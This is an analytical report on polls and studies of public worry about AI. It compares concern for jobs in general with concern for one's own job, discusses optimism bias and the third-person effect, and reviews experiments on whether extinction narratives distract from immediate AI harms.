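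The 16 ratings tended to rise and fall together. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Travis M. also ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few hidden traits behind many answers, and found one dominant factor that accounted for about half of the variation in all the answers. If people had separate sets of fears about work and about runaway machines, the analysis should have found at least two strong factors.

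If this is right, people who worry a lot about superintelligence usually also worry a lot about jobs, so it makes little sense to treat the two groups as rival camps. But some of the pattern could come from how people use rating scales. Participants who mark "very concerned" for everything, out of habit or hurry, make all 16 concerns look related, and the study can't separate them from people who actually have many fears.

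The sample was small and made up of people who sign up for online studies, and 74% of them said they had at least moderate knowledge of AI, so the exact shares are uncertain. But a split of 43% to 2.4% seems unlikely if the public were evenly balanced.

### How much the size of the gap depends on the question

The Economic Innovation Group's *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion* reports on more than 1,500 American workers who answered two questions with nearly identical options, one about AI and American workers and the other about AI and their own careers. While 42% saw AI as a threat to the availability or quality of jobs, only 24% saw it as a threat to their own career.

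Respondents were hardly more hopeful about themselves, since 31% saw AI as an opportunity for their own career and 28% as an opportunity for workers in general. They were less worried about themselves mostly because more of them chose "neutral or no impact" for their own career (38%) than for workers in general (24%). Many workers therefore seem to expect AI to have little effect on their careers, rather than to improve them.

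The online course provider Udemy and YouGov asked more than 4,500 adults in four countries about AI's impact on the economy and on their own occupation. According to Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves*, 70% of British respondents were concerned about the impact on the economy and 39% about the impact on their own occupation, compared with 72% and 47% in the United States. Udemy earns money when people decide they need new skills, so it has an interest in presenting calm workers as complacent, but its British figures are almost the same as King's College London's.

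SAN's *Half of Americans are using AI at work* reports that in a 2026 Fox News poll, 59% of registered voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates over the next five years, but 69% of those with jobs were not concerned about losing their own in that time.

The gap is smaller when pollsters ask whether AI is good or bad. In an October 2026 ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from a probability-based panel, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Pew found a similar gap of nine points in February 2026 when it asked about negative impacts on society and on oneself.

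| Poll | Collective side | Personal side | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University (2026), U.S. | 70% expect fewer job opportunities | 30% of the employed are concerned about their own job | 40 points |
| King's College London, UK workers | 69% worried about the economic impact of job losses | 38% worried about their own job | 31 points |
| YouGov and Udemy, UK | 70% concerned about the economy | 39% concerned about their own occupation | 31 points |
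| Fox News, U.S. voters | 59% expect more jobs lost than created | At most 31% of the employed are concerned about their own job | At least 28 points |
| YouGov and Udemy, U.S. | 72% concerned about the economy | 47% concerned about their own job | 25 points |
| Economic Innovation Group, U.S. workers | 42% see a threat to jobs | 24% see a threat to their own career | 18 points |
| ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos, U.S. | 57% say AI is bad for society | 49% say it is bad for them | 8 points |

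In all of these polls, the figure for jobs in general was higher than the figure for people's own jobs, by 8 to 40 points. The 40-point gap comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked all adults what they expected to happen to jobs in general but asked employed adults how concerned they were about their own. A person can expect fewer jobs without being concerned, as many of Pew's experts did, so the gap partly reflects the difference between expecting job losses and worrying about them.

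The smallest gap may arise because the question covers more than jobs. AI can be bad for someone personally because of fake videos, customer service bots or a noisy data center nearby, even if their job is safe. Retired people, who have no job to lose, can also say that AI is bad for them.

### Fear for one's own job since 2017

Gallup has the longest series on workers' worry about their own jobs. It surveys American workers every August, and since 2017 it has asked whether they worry that technology will soon make their job obsolete. In 2017, 13% did. The share stayed between 13% and 17% until 2021, according to the business association NJBIA, and rose to 22% in 2023, the first summer after ChatGPT came out. It was 20% in 2025 and reached a record 27% in August 2026, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026).

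The 2023 rise in worry came almost entirely from workers with college degrees. The share of them who were worried rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, while the share barely changed among workers without a degree. Lydia Saad, who directs Gallup's social research in the United States, told Marketplace (2023) that until then, workers without degrees had always been the most anxious about technology.

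The latest rise was broader. dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* reports that the share with this fear rose six points among graduates, to 25%, and eight points among other workers, to 29%. Over the same year, workers' fears of layoffs, shorter hours, lower wages and smaller benefits hardly changed. General gloom about the economy should have raised those fears too, so the increase probably has to do with technology itself.

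Gallup's question does not mention AI, which makes it useful for comparing years before and after ChatGPT. But a cashier who fears self-checkout machines can answer yes without thinking of AI.

A stricter question in another Gallup survey, in February 2026, produced a lower figure. According to LatestLY, 18% of employees thought it likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025. At organizations that had adopted AI, the share was 23%. Employees there may see the danger more easily, or organizations may adopt AI first where it can replace the most work.

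In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of employed Americans who were very or somewhat concerned that AI may make their job obsolete was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. The share who were not concerned at all fell from 56% to 48% in 2026.

More people report worry when the question includes their household. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 adults in June 2026, 53% worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and 37% did not worry at all (Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household*). Reuters interviewed Jennifer Schalhoub, a 62-year-old freelance writer in New Jersey, who had recently lost her work writing letters to government officials and suspected that AI had something to do with it.

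The household figure is far above Gallup's 27% and Quinnipiac's 30%, but simple arithmetic could explain much of the difference. Suppose that every worker has a 30% chance of being worried about his or her own job. In a household with two workers whose worries are independent, the chance that at least one of them is worried is

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%

Real couples don't worry independently, and many households have one worker or none. But a retired father who lives with his working daughter counts in the household poll and not in the other two. People may also worry more about a spouse's job than the spouse does.

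In the same month The Center Square, a news service, reported a poll of 2,585 registered voters in which about 70% were at least somewhat concerned that AI could replace "their jobs" (The Center Square's *Poll*). The household figure makes it hard to believe that these voters all feared for their own jobs, since only 53% feared for anyone in their household, themselves included. The chart that accompanied the poll was titled "Concerns About AI Replacing Workers", so the respondents may have been answering about workers in general. In that case 70% is an ordinary level of concern, and the article misreported it as concern about the respondents' own jobs.

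### Which occupations worry most

Few surveys have enough respondents to compare single occupations, but ETS, a nonprofit that develops educational tests, surveyed U.S. workers and compared industries. *Most US Workers Fear Obsolescence In AI Era* (Prenori, 2026) reports that 58% of the workers surveyed feared becoming obsolete in the future workforce. The share was 74% among technology workers and 73% in financial services.

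ETS's 58% is more than twice Gallup's figure for a similar fear, but the questions differ. Gallup asked about jobs becoming obsolete soon because of technology, while ETS asked about workers themselves becoming obsolete at some point in the future. Workers in the ETS survey mostly blamed their own lack of experience with new tools. ETS, which measures skills, also benefits if workers worry about theirs. The ranking of industries is probably more reliable than the percentages, since these problems affect every industry.

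The Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, found that service workers, such as those in shops, hospitals and restaurants, were clearly more likely than others to see AI as a threat to jobs in general. But no broad type of work predicted whether people feared for their own career. Workers who earned less than $50,000 a year were 8 to 9 points more likely to fear for their own career, and those who didn't use AI were 18 points more likely.

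Both findings can be true because the think tank's categories were so broad. White-collar work includes the programmer whose employer has just bought an AI coding tool and the school principal who uses AI to write newsletters, so averaging their answers hides the programmer's fear.

The same problem affects comparisons by education, which researchers often use as a rough substitute for occupation. In the British survey, 45% of workers with higher education were worried about AI replacing them, compared with 34% of those without. Graduates were also more likely to say that AI could already do at least some of their work to their own standard (49% against 33%) and to be excited about AI making their job easier or more interesting (41% against 28%). People whose work is closest to what AI does seem to be both more worried and more excited about it.

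In Gallup's American survey, by contrast, workers without degrees were slightly more worried than graduates. This may be because Gallup asked about "technology", which includes the machines that have threatened factory and shop workers' jobs for decades.

King's College London asked the British public how AI would affect ten jobs. Respondents could say that it would replace the job, reduce the number of such jobs, change how people do the work or have no effect.

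| Occupation | Expect AI to replace it or reduce its numbers |
|---|---|
| Computer programmer | 46% |
| Graphic designer | 44% |
| Journalist | 30% |
| Company director | 20% |
| Retail assistant | 20% |
| Teacher | 19% |
| Doctor | 12% |
| Truck driver | 10% |
| Care worker | 8% |
| Builder | 8% |

Although 57% of the public expected widespread unemployment, fewer than half expected job losses even among programmers. People probably find it easier to believe in mass unemployment than to say who will lose their jobs. A less likely explanation is that both expectations are right, and the losses will come from occupations that were not on the list, such as office clerks and call-center agents, or from many small reductions. When people had to say which workers were most at risk, 38% named junior and entry-level professionals, 22% workers in routine manual jobs, and only 5% skilled manual workers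 such as plumbers.

The public and the people in an occupation can disagree widely about how AI will affect it, as they do about truck driving. Nearly half of the British public thought AI would have no effect on truck driving. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Theusch agrees with the AI experts in Pew's 2024 survey, who were much more pessimistic about truck drivers than the public was. He is only one driver, but he has more reason than most people to follow the news about self-driving trucks.

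### Whether the gap is closing

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. The share of employed adults concerned about their own job rose from 21% to 30% over the same period, so the gap between the two grew from 35 to 40 points.

That increase is too small to prove that the gap is widening. If each poll had 1,000 respondents, 650 of them employed, chance could change the gap by about six points. Although the gap grew in percentage points, it shrank in relative terms, because personal worry started from a much lower level. The share who expected fewer opportunities was 2.7 times the share concerned about their own job in 2025, and 2.3 times in 2026.

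Other polls suggest that the gap between expecting job losses and fearing for one's own job has stayed about the same. In Gallup's polls, 22% of workers feared for their own job in 2023, 20% in 2025 and 27% in 2026. The share of adults who told Pew they expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country rose by seven points between 2024 and 2026, about as much as Gallup's figure did. The comparison is rough because the years differ and Pew surveyed all adults, not just workers.

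Worry about workers in general can't keep rising at this speed for long, because it is already near its limit. In October 2026, 84% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was a threat to American workers (Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). Workers' worry about their own jobs has much more room to grow. If AI's abilities keep improving and workers keep noticing, the gap between the two will probably narrow within a few years.

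Polls of workers may be slow to show this. Gallup and Quinnipiac ask only people with jobs whether they fear losing them, so they miss people whom AI has already put out of work and who would have said yes. Schalhoub, the freelance writer, could still appear in the household poll, but not in the polls of workers if she found no other work. So far there are probably too few people like her to affect the results much. But in a wave of layoffs, the most worried workers would leave the sample first, and personal worry among those who remained could look lower than it had been among the whole workforce.

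## Whether people misjudge their own risk

In surveys, about half as many workers fear for their own job as for jobs in general. Most workers can be right to think they will probably keep their job even if AI eliminates a large share of all jobs, so this gap isn't necessarily wishful thinking.

### What everyone's risk must add up to

Suppose AI will eliminate a fifth of all jobs in the next five years, and 100 workers each know exactly how likely they are to lose their jobs to it.

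| Workers | Number | Risk for each | Expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call-center and data-entry staff | 10 | 80% | 8 |
| Other office staff | 30 | 30% | 9 |
| Builders, nurses, cooks | 60 | 5% | 3 |
| **All** | **100** | **20% on average** | **20** |

Suppose 100 workers know that 20 of their jobs will go within five years. If some face a much higher risk than others, 90 of them can still be right to say that they will probably keep their job. If everyone has the same risk, all 100 can say "probably not me", and about 20 will be out of work five years later even though their estimate was correct.

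The rule is that the mean of individual risks equals the expected share of jobs lost:

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n = expected share lost

where p₁ is the first worker's chance of losing the job, p₂ the second worker's, and n the number of workers. It holds even if many jobs stand or fall together, as they do when a whole call center closes. It also limits how many workers can be in serious danger. If the average is 20%, at most 40 workers in 100 can have a risk of one half or more, because 40 such workers already account for 20 expected losses. At least 60 in 100 are more likely than not to keep their job.

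Some combinations of answers can't be right, though. Suppose 1,000 workers put their own risk of losing their job at 5% on average, but also forecast that 30% of their jobs will disappear over the same years. Their own risks add up to 50 lost jobs and their forecast to 300, so at least one estimate must be wrong, but we can't tell which from the answers alone. If 300 jobs go, the workers underestimated their own risk, whereas if 50 go, they judged their own risk well on average and their forecast for the group was too high.

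The arithmetic also doesn't show that any particular worker is wrong. A plumber who puts her own risk at 2% and the overall job loss at 30% may be right about both. The estimates contradict each other only across the whole group, because its members can't all be safer than the group's average.

In a July 2017 poll of 1,600 readers of the news site Quartz, 90% thought that automation would eliminate up to half of all jobs within five years, but 91% saw no risk to their own job (Route Fifty, 2017). If those 91% were right, at most 9% of the group could lose their jobs. Both answers could be correct only if "up to half" meant less than a tenth, or if Quartz readers had much safer jobs than other people, which is possible. The United States had more jobs in 2022 than in 2017, so the readers had judged their own jobs better than the economy.

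### Different years, different people

Few polls about AI make it possible to check whether people misjudge their own risk. The share of people who expect fewer jobs doesn't show how many fewer they expect, and an answer of "concerned" doesn't give a probability. Even with exact numbers, the estimates being compared must cover the same years and the same people.

A worker's risk of losing her job to AI grows with the period considered. If she has a 2% chance of losing it in any one year, she has about a 10% chance over five years and a 33% chance over 20. Gallup has asked workers about their own jobs over five years, while Pew asks the public about the country's jobs over 20, so she could give Gallup an optimistic answer and Pew a pessimistic one without changing her mind. If she plans to retire in five years, her own risk over 20 years is also only about 10%.

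Including retired people in a poll can also create a gap between the share of jobs people expect the country to lose and the share of people who expect to lose their own, even if everyone predicts correctly. Suppose 600 of 1,000 adults work and a fifth of their jobs disappear. The 120 people who lose their jobs are 20% of the workers but 12% of the adults, so a poll of all 1,000 would show an eight-point gap.

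### Losses that fall on people whom nobody hired

A firm can also shrink without dismissing anyone. Suppose an accounting firm has 100 employees, and five leave every year for reasons unrelated to AI. The firm used to replace them, but software now does the beginners' work, so it stops hiring. After four years a fifth of the jobs are gone, and every employee who put the risk of dismissal at zero was right. The people who lose out are the 20 graduates the firm would otherwise have hired, and a poll of its employees would not include them.

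Something like this may be happening in American offices. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and the nonprofit RAISE US estimated in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* that the country had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 trend to about 33.4 million jobs and compared that with the actual 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers wrote that the missing workers were "not being hired in the first place" rather than being laid off.

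The report's evidence that AI plays a part comes from job ads. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021 to 2026 average, while that share hardly changed across the whole economy. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of the missing jobs.

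The size of the shortfall also depends on the trend used to measure it. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the steady 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019 and finds about 3 million fewer jobs in white-collar industries than that trend would have produced. He calls this an approximation and thinks the gap would still be 2 million after lowering the estimate generously. Nobody knows how many people offices would have hired without AI, so both figures are better evidence that hiring has slowed than that AI slowed it.

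RAISE US has a stake in the subject. It began with more than $500 million for education and training programs, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, according to AP's *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). AI companies would presumably like the damage to be repairable through training. But the president of the union federation AFL-CIO sits on its advisory board, and a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs reflects poorly on AI.

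People who can't get hired are easy to overlook while unemployment is low, and polls of workers miss them. According to Marketplace's *Frozen labor market leaves job seekers struggling* (2026), forecasters in early December 2026 expected an unemployment rate of 4.1%, but more than one in four unemployed people had been looking for work for at least six months, the highest share since 2021. Isaia Butler, a 23-year-old Californian, had gone six or eight months without work and suspected that only software was reading his applications.

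For people's estimates of their own risk to add up to the total job loss, a pollster would have to include those who would have held the missing jobs. But these people can't report a fear of losing a job they never had, and most will never know which firm would have hired them.

### What workers' own estimates add up to

For *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 25,100 American workers in six waves between December 2024 and March 2026. They asked workers how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to lose their jobs within two years because of generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The average answer was 20%.

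Workers as a group therefore don't believe their jobs are safe. If their average estimate is right, one in five will lose a job to AI by about the spring of 2028. That share is within the range of 10% to 20% unemployment that Dario Amodei has warned of, though some of these people would quickly find other work.

Among workers who didn't use AI in their jobs, 53% put their risk below 5%, but the group's average was 18%. If those below 5% averaged 2%, the rest must have averaged about 36%. Other surveys mostly reflect the workers who see little risk. In a 2025 survey of 20,262 U.S. workers by SHRM, the professional association for human resources staff, a majority put the chance that automation or generative AI would displace their current job within five years at 10% or less. In Ipsos' *What workers are saying about AI*, 6% of workers think AI will replace their job. But the share of workers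 who expect to be replaced is a poor estimate of job losses. If every worker had a 20% risk and knew it, none would expect to be replaced, and a fifth would still lose their jobs.

The 20% figure also has weaknesses. Until the last wave, Hartley and colleagues asked only workers who used AI, so their 18% comes from a single month. Some people may also answer 50% because they have no idea, which would push the average up.

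The 20% figure is much too high compared with what has happened so far. Hartley and colleagues compared occupations more and less exposed to AI as the technology spread, and found no statistically significant change in job postings or the rate of job loss. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out anything like mass displacement. Fortune (2026) reported on a YouGov survey of 1,250 workers, commissioned by a sociologist in the summer of 2026, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. The survey left out people who were still unemployed, and dismissed workers often have to guess why they lost their jobs.

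We won't know whether the 20% is wrong until 2028, and AI may take jobs much faster than it has until now. But workers are usually quite good at this kind of forecast. In 2024 they put their chance of losing their job for any reason within a year at 13% on average, slightly below the actual rate of 16%. So far, AI has taken far fewer jobs than workers feared.

### Optimism about oneself

One reason to suspect that people misjudge their own risks is optimism bias, the tendency to rate one's own chance of a bad event below that of comparable people. In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, Weinstein (1980) asked 258 college students how likely they were to experience 42 events compared with their classmates. On the whole, they rated their own chances above average for the good events and below average for the bad ones. The class as a whole can't have better chances than its own average,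 so some of the students must have been wrong.

Weinstein's students compared themselves with people much like them, but polls about AI usually compare a worker with all workers. A nurse who thinks she is safer than the average worker may just know that hospitals can't find enough nurses. To show that she is biased, a pollster would have to ask whether she also thinks she is safer than other nurses.

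Even a comparison with similar people can mislead. In a critique with the same title as Weinstein's paper, *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011), Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed that unbiased answers can look optimistic for purely statistical reasons. In the table of 100 workers, for example, the 60 with a 5% risk would be right to call themselves safer than average. A researcher who only counted the answers would wrongly conclude that the group was optimistic, even if every worker knew their risk exactly. The bias is probably still real. *A primer on unrealistic optimism*, a review of the research, describes it as commonplace, though it has well-established limits.

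If optimism bias applies to AI, workers should underrate their own danger even when they compare themselves with colleagues in the same occupation. In the closest test, a 2023 study by Lergetporer and colleagues cited in *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), workers underestimated how far machines could automate their occupations and changed their training plans once they learned more. They erred in the direction the theory predicts, but automated tasks don't always mean lost jobs, so people who underestimate automation don't necessarily underestimate their risk of dismissal.

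### What people learn from the news and from their own work

Tom Tyler and Fay Lomax Cook offered an explanation that doesn't depend on wishful thinking. In 1984, their three studies supported the idea that media reports change people's judgments about society more than their judgments about their own risk. Tyler and Cook concluded that people form the two judgments separately. For example, a hairdresser who reads about layoffs at a software company learns something about the country but almost nothing about her own salon.

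If Tyler and Cook are right, years of headlines about AI should have raised people's worry for society much more than their worry for themselves, which should depend on what they see at work. Researchers have mainly tested the prediction about work, and their results mostly support it.

In *Substance or Spectacle?*, Ford (2026) used a Pew survey from December 2022 to compare three explanations of the personal–collective gap. He argues that the size of the gap can't prove a bias, because nobody has yet observed workers' true risks, but that frequent AI users' answers can help test the explanations. If workers feel safe because AI is remote from their lives, frequent users should be more likely to apply their expectations about others to themselves. If workers take comfort in AI's failures, frequent users should be less likely to apply those expectations to themselves, since they have seen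 more failures. If feeling safer than others is a fixed trait, as Weinstein's work suggests, how often people use AI should make no difference.

In the survey of about 5,100 employed adults, 71% expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, and 40% expected one on themselves. People who expected a major impact on workers were more likely than others to expect one on themselves, by about 40 percentage points among light users and about 50 among heavy users. So the fixed trait can't be the whole explanation, though it might account for some of the gap that remains among heavy users.

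Ford's data suit the question less well than his reasoning does. He treats a "major impact" as a risk, but a worker may expect the impact to be good. ChatGPT was about two weeks old when the workers were surveyed, yet 35% of them already counted as heavy users of AI, so many were presumably thinking of voice assistants or film recommendations.

Hartley and colleagues' evidence is more recent and concerns job loss directly. Among people in the same broad occupation and with similar backgrounds, those who used AI ten more hours a week estimated their risk 3.2 points higher. Workers with above-average fear were more likely to use AI for programming, mathematics or designing technology, while less fearful ones were more likely to use it for writing. A programmer who sees AI do the core of her job learns more about her prospects than a manager who uses it to polish emails. But the study can't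 rule out that frightened workers use AI more because they want to keep up.

*What is Work For?* (2026) used separate sets of questions to measure how much people saw AI as a threat to their own job and to society. In Denmark, and especially in India, people who actively used AI at work saw a greater threat to their own job but a smaller one to society. This fits the idea that people form the two judgments from different information.

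These studies do not test the media part of the explanation. To test it, researchers would have to show news about AI layoffs to a random half of their respondents and then ask all respondents about the country's jobs and their own.

### Other people's gullibility

The sociologist W. Phillips Davison described a related pattern in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). People who see a persuasive message usually think it influences others more than themselves. He supported this with several small experiments and older polls. In *The Third Person Effect*, Monck quotes one of his examples, from 1945, in which nearly four in five Americans said the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes toward Jews in the United States, but over half expected other people's attitudes to change.

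Davison's effect should be strongest where AI acts on people's minds, as chatbots and fake videos do. King's College London's split sample is consistent with this: far more people thought AI was harming people's ability to think than thought it was harming their own. The effect fits layoffs less well, because an employer can replace a clerk with software without persuading the clerk of anything.

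Davison also thought that people act on their beliefs about others. A voter who is sure she can spot a fake video may still want the government to ban fake videos, because she thinks her neighbors will fall for them. The King's College survey shows that people see their own risk differently from other people's, but not whether this leads them to support such rules.

Davison ended by asking whether people overestimate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves. The same question applies to the workers whose estimates of their own risk add up to 50 lost jobs but whose forecast adds up to 300.

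### Voting on the nation's economy

Donald Kinder and Roderick Kiewiet studied how such judgments affect voting. In *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, they examined the answers of individual voters in American congressional elections from 1956 to 1976 and found that personal economic grievances hardly affected the vote. In *Sociotropic Politics* (1981), they developed the alternative view that voters respond to the state of the national economy, which they called "sociotropic" voting.

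Sociotropic voters, who judge a government by the national economy, may still be selfish. Wikisum's *Kinder and Kiewiet*, students' notes on the study, stresses that the theory concerns the information voters use, not their motives. A selfish voter may judge a government by national unemployment because his own pay depends on many things besides the government.

A critic pointed out in 1983 that the weak link between personal hardship and votes doesn't prove that people put the nation first. Most differences between one voter's finances and another's have causes that no government controls, such as illness or a bad boss. Voters who cared only about their own finances, but blamed the government only for what it had done, would also ignore most of these differences. Lockerbie (2006) was still examining the question in *Economics and Politics*.

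Kinder and Kiewiet's theory predicts that feeling safe has little effect on people's politics, though it doesn't explain why they feel safe. Under this theory, a worker with a secure job may support limits on AI because he expects the country to lose jobs. This could help explain why politicians talk about millions of lost jobs to voters who mostly expect to keep theirs. The prediction seems largely untested for AI. A proper test would survey the same people about their worry for their own jobs, their worry for jobs nationally, and their views on AI policy, then check which worry better predicts their support.

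### Extinction includes oneself

A worker who expects mass unemployment can reasonably hope to keep her own job, but she could not survive human extinction. Her risk of being killed by AI is therefore at least as high as the risk that AI kills everyone, provided she would otherwise still be alive when it happened. If she sees a 10% chance that AI will end humanity within 20 years, and is sure to live that long otherwise, she must put her own chance of being killed by AI at 10% or more.

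Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI above 1% but her own risk of dying in it at 1% contradicts herself, and a pollster can see the mistake from her answers alone. Optimism bias usually leads people to think a harm is more likely to happen to others than to them. Nobody can consistently believe that about extinction, so people can only underestimate the chance that it happens at all.

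A person may still feel differently about the threat to humanity and the threat to herself. She may dread the end of humanity mainly because of her grandchildren, or picture "humanity" as a crowd she isn't part of. A man of 90 can be very worried for humanity and hardly at all for himself, since he doesn't expect to be alive in 20 years.

Personal and collective harm differ again when a disaster leaves some people alive. If terrorists used AI to design a plague that killed one person in ten, the risk of dying would average 10%, and a healthy man on a remote farm could reasonably think he would probably live. A permanent loss of human control falls between extinction and such a plague. Everyone alive would lose a say in the future, but some people might live comfortably without one, and those who expect to do so have less to fear for themselves.

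## An experiment on whether talk of extinction distracts from jobs and bias

Critics of the extinction warnings think they distract people from problems such as bias and job losses. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested this distraction hypothesis in 2024 and found little sign that reading about extinction makes people take those problems less seriously. They did not test whether talk of extinction reduces the attention newspapers or parliaments give to those problems, which is what many of the critics care about.

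### What the critics claim

Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, research director at the Distributed AI Research Institute, made the case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list harms AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, surveillance, fake pornography and housing discrimination, and say some employers lay workers off and then rehire them for less money to correct a machine's output. They argue that company laboratories publish bad research that serves to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

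The journal Nature made a similar argument in an editorial in June 2023, a few weeks after the extinction statement. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) identify two complaints in the editorial. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine drives countries to race each other, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulation. The second is that doomsday talk lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

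Critics still argue that talk of extinction distracts from jobs and bias. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, writes that cigarette makers in the 1950s answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, whereas AI companies flood the debate with future risks. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender making a similar point to the BBC in May 2026.

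Calling talk of extinction a "distraction" also implies that the risk is too small to deserve the attention. The philosopher Huw Price challenges that judgment in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), his reply to Nature. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people should take it seriously, and that the editors could not have been certain enough to dismiss this one. He also asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. An experiment can show whether talk of extinction draws attention away from other risks, but whether it should depends partly on how likely extinction is. If the chance is practically zero, any attention it gets is wasted. If it is 5%, the median answer researchers gave AI Impacts, some attention probably ought to move.

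### Five headlines and three ratings

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three online experiments with 10,800 people. They preregistered all three, filing their hypotheses before collecting the data so that they could not choose them afterwards to suit the results.

| Study | Date | Participants | What they rated |
|---|---|---|---|
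| 1 | February 1, 2024 | 3,000 in the U.S. | Capability |
| 2 | May 21, 2024 | 1,500 in the U.S., 1,500 in the UK | Likelihood, impact |
| 3 | June 13, 2024 | 4,800 in the U.S. | Capability, likelihood, impact |

Each study had four groups. Three of them each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a catastrophic risk, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant. Participants therefore saw no tabloid-style coverage.

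The participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1 they rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later realized that this question mixed several things. Someone who believes that AI could design a plague but that nobody will let it might not know what number to give. So in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 combined all three ratings to see whether the earlier results would hold.

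### What the headlines changed

The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. A p-value shown as 0.00 is less than 0.005.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | p | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
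| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
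| Impact, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The adjusted column is there because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, 27 of them in Study 2. Researchers usually accept a result if its p-value is below 0.05, which means that they accept one in 20 by luck when nothing is going on. If the 27 tests were independent and none of the effects were real, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

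1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%

The adjustment raises each p-value to make up for this.

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was small, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and on the ten-point scale it was no longer statistically significant after the adjustment. It still matters for the rest of the experiment, because if the headlines had changed nothing, participants might have skipped them, and the lack of any distraction would be weak evidence.

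In Study 1, the extinction headlines raised ratings of immediate harms by 0.18 points, whereas distraction should have lowered them. The increase held after the adjustment. The increase in Study 3 was smaller and could have been due to chance. Perhaps people who have just read that AI may kill everyone find it easier to believe that it will also produce fake news.

In Study 3, all four groups also thought AI was more able, and more likely, to cause immediate harms than catastrophes. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd, because biased decisions seem much less serious than the end of humanity. By contrast, voters in the 2023 survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues rated existential risks as much more severe than other risks. The participants in Study 3 may have used the top of the scale for anything very bad.

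### The result that leaned towards distraction

In Study 2, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The result looked solid before the adjustment, but afterwards its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Such a narrow miss is a poor reason to ignore the result, since the threshold is a convention and a p-value of 0.049 would have been hardly any stronger evidence.

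The better reason is that the effect did not replicate in Study 3, where the same headlines raised the same rating by 0.11 points, a change well within chance. Based on the p-value, the true effect in Study 3 was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. That rules out a fall as large as Study 2's, but not a small one.

The two studies also differed in ways that could have affected the results. Half the participants in Study 2 were British, while all of those in Study 3 were American. Each person in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, whereas everyone in Study 3, including the control group, rated all of them. If thinking about extinction makes bias look minor by comparison, the control group in Study 3 also had more opportunity to make that comparison, which would shrink the difference between the groups.

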